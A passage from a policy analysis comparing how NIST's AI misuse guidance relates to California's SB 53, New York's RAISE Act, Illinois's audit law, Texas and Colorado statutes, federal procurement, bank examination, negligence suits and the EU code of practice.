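The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property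 damage. The definition only includes incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

The framework has to address ten topics, including how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company that made little use of standards could probably comply by saying so. The law doesn't name any NIST documents. The misuse draft would be hard to call a national standard because NIST hasn't finished it, and trade groups would dispute that it represents an industry consensus.

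But a company must also do what its framework says, or pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it writes that it will red-team its safeguards as NIST recommends in Practice 4.2, that recommendation becomes a legal duty. This gives its lawyers a reason to have it promise as little as possible. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages companies from exaggerating but not from being vague.

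Another provision could make federal guidance binding more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. The misuse draft wouldn't qualify because it sets no deadline for reports, while California requires them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The US institute's incident practices of October 2026 are a better candidate because they advise developers to notify the government, but they would need to match California's requirements.

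Under those requirements, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Center for AI Policy had complained of a similar gap in NIST's draft.

### Similar ideas, different sources

Much of SB 53 resembles NIST's misuse draft, as both cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testers, protection of the weights, and incidents. This overlap doesn't show that the legislators took these ideas from NIST, and companies' own practices look like a more direct source. The legislators wrote in their findings that major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", and that not all of them were reporting enough.

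SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. This requirement is closer to NIST's first draft, which asked for a limit on each threat, than to the second draft, which dropped that request.

The two texts also treat marginal risk differently. NIST counts other AI models among the existing tools. California excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Suppose one chatbot already gives out a recipe for a nerve agent that appears nowhere else. Under NIST's approach, a second chatbot that gives the same recipe adds little risk. California's exclusion wouldn't cover the second chatbot, because the only other source is a foundation model. California's approach therefore avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up, at least for information of this kind.

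### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers nearly the same ten topics. Its wording is slightly stricter because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. According to the text published by the Senate, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

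An earlier version of New York's act went further than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the earlier version, which would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The legislature replaced that version with one much closer to California's.

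Illinois added outside audits in a bill that passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. California's legislators had dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

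Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework from January 1, 2028, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

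Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification. However, the auditor verifies compliance with the act's section on frameworks, not the safety of the model, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

The audits may nevertheless give NIST's guidance some practical force. Auditors need criteria, and the act refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that people in AI safety have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. An auditor checking a company's promise to red-team its model could start with the records NIST lists for red-teaming, such as those on the team's skills, access and time. If several auditors did this, developers would have to keep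 those records even though no law mentions them.

Illinois also lets a designated federal guidance document replace its whole act, while California allows this only for incident reporting. But the document must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and the misuse draft does not.

### Laws that name NIST

Texas and Colorado both used NIST guidance to help companies defend themselves. They cited the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide for organizations that build or use AI, or a companion to it. Neither state cited the misuse draft.

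| Law | Names a NIST document? | Effect of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Binds a company that adopts it in its framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 2028 | No | Same, with a yearly audit |
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | Yes, the Generative AI Profile | Can support a defense |
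| Colorado's original AI act, repealed in May 2026 | Yes, the AI Risk Management Framework | Could have helped show reasonable care |

Lawyers disagree about what the Texas defense requires. DLA Piper (2025) lists two separate defenses: discovering a violation through testing, such as red teaming, and substantially complying with NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or another recognized framework. Greenberg Traurig reads the law the same way. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance with a framework as a condition for using the discovery defense.

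A company that followed NIST's advice but learned of its violation from the attorney general would have a defense on the first reading but not on the second. The passage DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which suggests that compliance with a framework counts only if the company found the problem through its own review. A court may have to decide. Greenberg Traurig gives a penalty range of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure, which is modest for a large developer.

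Texas law also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document. This keeps the law up to date but lets federal officials change a legal defense in Texas without a vote there. The Trump administration has already told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its general framework.

Colorado's law had a stronger link to NIST. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that businesses using AI for important decisions had to take reasonable care, and could demonstrate it with a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework. The trade group SIIA cited this law when it worried about legislatures making guidance compulsory.

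The legislature replaced the law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it drops both the duty of care and the requirement to have a risk management program. Colorado businesses therefore lost a legal reason to follow NIST's framework, although NIST had not changed it.

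### Buyers and bank examiners

The federal government buys a lot of software and can refuse to buy products that perform poorly in tests. In March 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for other agencies, evaluate AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing AI before agencies adopt it and tools for measuring its performance afterward. GSA says that CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies.

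Neither announcement mentions a standard that vendors must meet. An agency could create one through a contract. Defense contracts already do this for cybersecurity, requiring companies that hold certain sensitive information to follow a NIST publication on protecting it. Congress has also told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in an article on Mondaq, expect the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it does so.

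Government purchasing will probably give more force to NIST's advice on benchmarks than to its advice on misuse. An agency that buys an assistant to summarize documents wants to know whether the summaries are accurate and the system is secure, but it has little reason to pay for a study of whether the same model could help someone make a virus.

Bank supervision works less directly. The November 2026 framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) doesn't set enforceable standards, and its language is tentative throughout. For example, the OCC writes that a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of a failure. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

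Even so, examiners may use the framework to decide what to look at, and its sixteen components include testing, documentation and the risks of relying on vendors. The OCC suggests that even a simple AI agent that can make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If a bank used such an agent, an examiner might ask how the bank tested it, and the bank might then ask the developer, which the OCC doesn't supervise, for its test results. If the developer had none, the bank could buy from someone else, and the examiner would have influenced the developer without enforcing anything.

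### Guidance as evidence in court

Suppose criminals use a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage. Guidance is most useful for showing a lack of reasonable care. The hospital's expert witness could point out that NIST recommended red-teaming the safeguards and that the developer hadn't done so.

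The developer could reply that the guidance was voluntary, or that it had used another method that worked equally well. NIST allows such substitutes but suggests documenting the reasons for them. A developer that had done so would have a much stronger defense than one that had to reconstruct its reasons years later.

A court wouldn't have to accept either side's view of the guidance. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings they could have received by radio. Few tugs carried suitable radios, but the appeals court still held the owners responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer could therefore lose a case even if it had followed common practice. It could also win after departing from NIST's advice if the advice made little sense for its model.

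It is unclear whether any American court has used an AI safety institute's guidance as evidence of reasonable care. The misuse guidance first appeared in July 2024, and lawsuits can take years, so an absence of rulings would be weak evidence of what courts will do.

A draft would probably carry less weight than a final text, but lawyers at Crowell & Moring think a preliminary NIST draft on cybersecurity and AI could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs. Law firms have an interest in making guidance sound important to clients, but the prediction is reasonable because even an unfinished draft can show that a developer should have known about a danger and that a precaution was available.

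NIST's two drafts on misuse complicate the argument. The hospital's lawyers could cite the first draft, which included the option of canceling a risky release. The developer's lawyers could reply that NIST dropped that option from the second draft because it had reconsidered.

Causation may be a greater obstacle than the status of the guidance. In the earlier phishing example, only 50 of the 250 successful campaigns, or 20%, would have failed without the unprotected model. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50%, so a hospital with no evidence beyond these averages would lose, however careless the developer had been. It would need evidence about its own case, such as chat records showing that the criminals kept failing until the model helped them.

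The new state laws don't make such lawsuits much easier. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private parties no right to sue. But all three leave other legal duties in place, so victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the documents these laws require companies to publish could become evidence.

### The EU's code of practice

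The EU started with a law and then asked experts to write the guidance. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

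The act doesn't explain in detail how to do these things. Independent experts did so in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act until formal European standards are ready. Meta announced that it wouldn't sign, and developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. Following the code isn't conclusive proof, but it is likely to be easier than inventing an alternative and persuading the EU's AI Office to accept it.

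| Subject | EU code, safety and security chapter | NIST's second misuse draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Similar weapons; hacking; sexual abuse material; not loss of control |
| Acceptable risk | Developer defines criteria in advance | Developer considers its risk tolerance |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team |
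| Report on the model | Goes to the AI Office | Goes to the public |
| Serious incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No deadline or named government office |

The testing methods are more alike than this comparison suggests. Under both documents, developers should work out how harm could occur, draw out the model's full abilities, and consider what a realistic attacker could do. A developer could use much of the same evidence for both. Its biggest extra tasks in Europe would be testing for loss of control and manipulation, and finding qualified outsiders.

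Outside evaluation also makes the European system harder to classify. Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. That description fits much of the act, but under the code, outside evaluators usually have to test the riskiest models. They examine the model itself, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

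The penalties also differ greatly. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. In California, the same company would risk at most $1 million per violation, which it might treat as a routine expense.

### Whether optional advice can serve as law

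Guidance that NIST wrote as optional can make poor law. Many of the recommendations begin with "Consider", so if a statute made them compulsory, a developer could comply by considering each one and rejecting it. Some others would require practices that have no reliable method, a concern SIIA has raised.

Vague guidance causes a different problem when a law treats compliance with it as a defense. A company can easily claim to have substantially complied with a document that leaves most decisions to the company's own judgment. The company gets a legal benefit, and the public gets little protection in return. Lawmakers who want to offer such a defense should at least ask for records showing what the company did.

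Turning guidance into law could also make the guidance worse. Companies would have more reason to contest its wording, and NIST's staff might leave out useful advice on immature methods because a court could later treat it as a requirement.

The best argument for basing laws on voluntary guidance is that lawmakers have few better texts to use. State legislatures don't test AI models, and detailed statutes go out of date quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 as hard to update, because the law provides only for an annual report with recommendations to the legislature. The group wanted federal agencies to be able to start a formal standard-setting process, based partly on existing industry commitments, and then hold companies to the resulting standards.

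Having an agency turn guidance into rules through a formal process would be better than copying it straight into a statute. The agency could leave out practices that nobody knows how to carry out and rewrite the others so that an auditor could check them. For example, "consider how much time the red team had" could become "record how many hours the red team worked". But developers may release several generations of models before the process ends.

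Until then, a legislature could require developers to follow a named version of the guidance or publish their reasons for departing from it. Developers could still use better methods, and they would not have to follow guidance that they could not carry out. But a company could publish a poor excuse, so the rule would work only if an auditor, customer or court was willing to challenge it.
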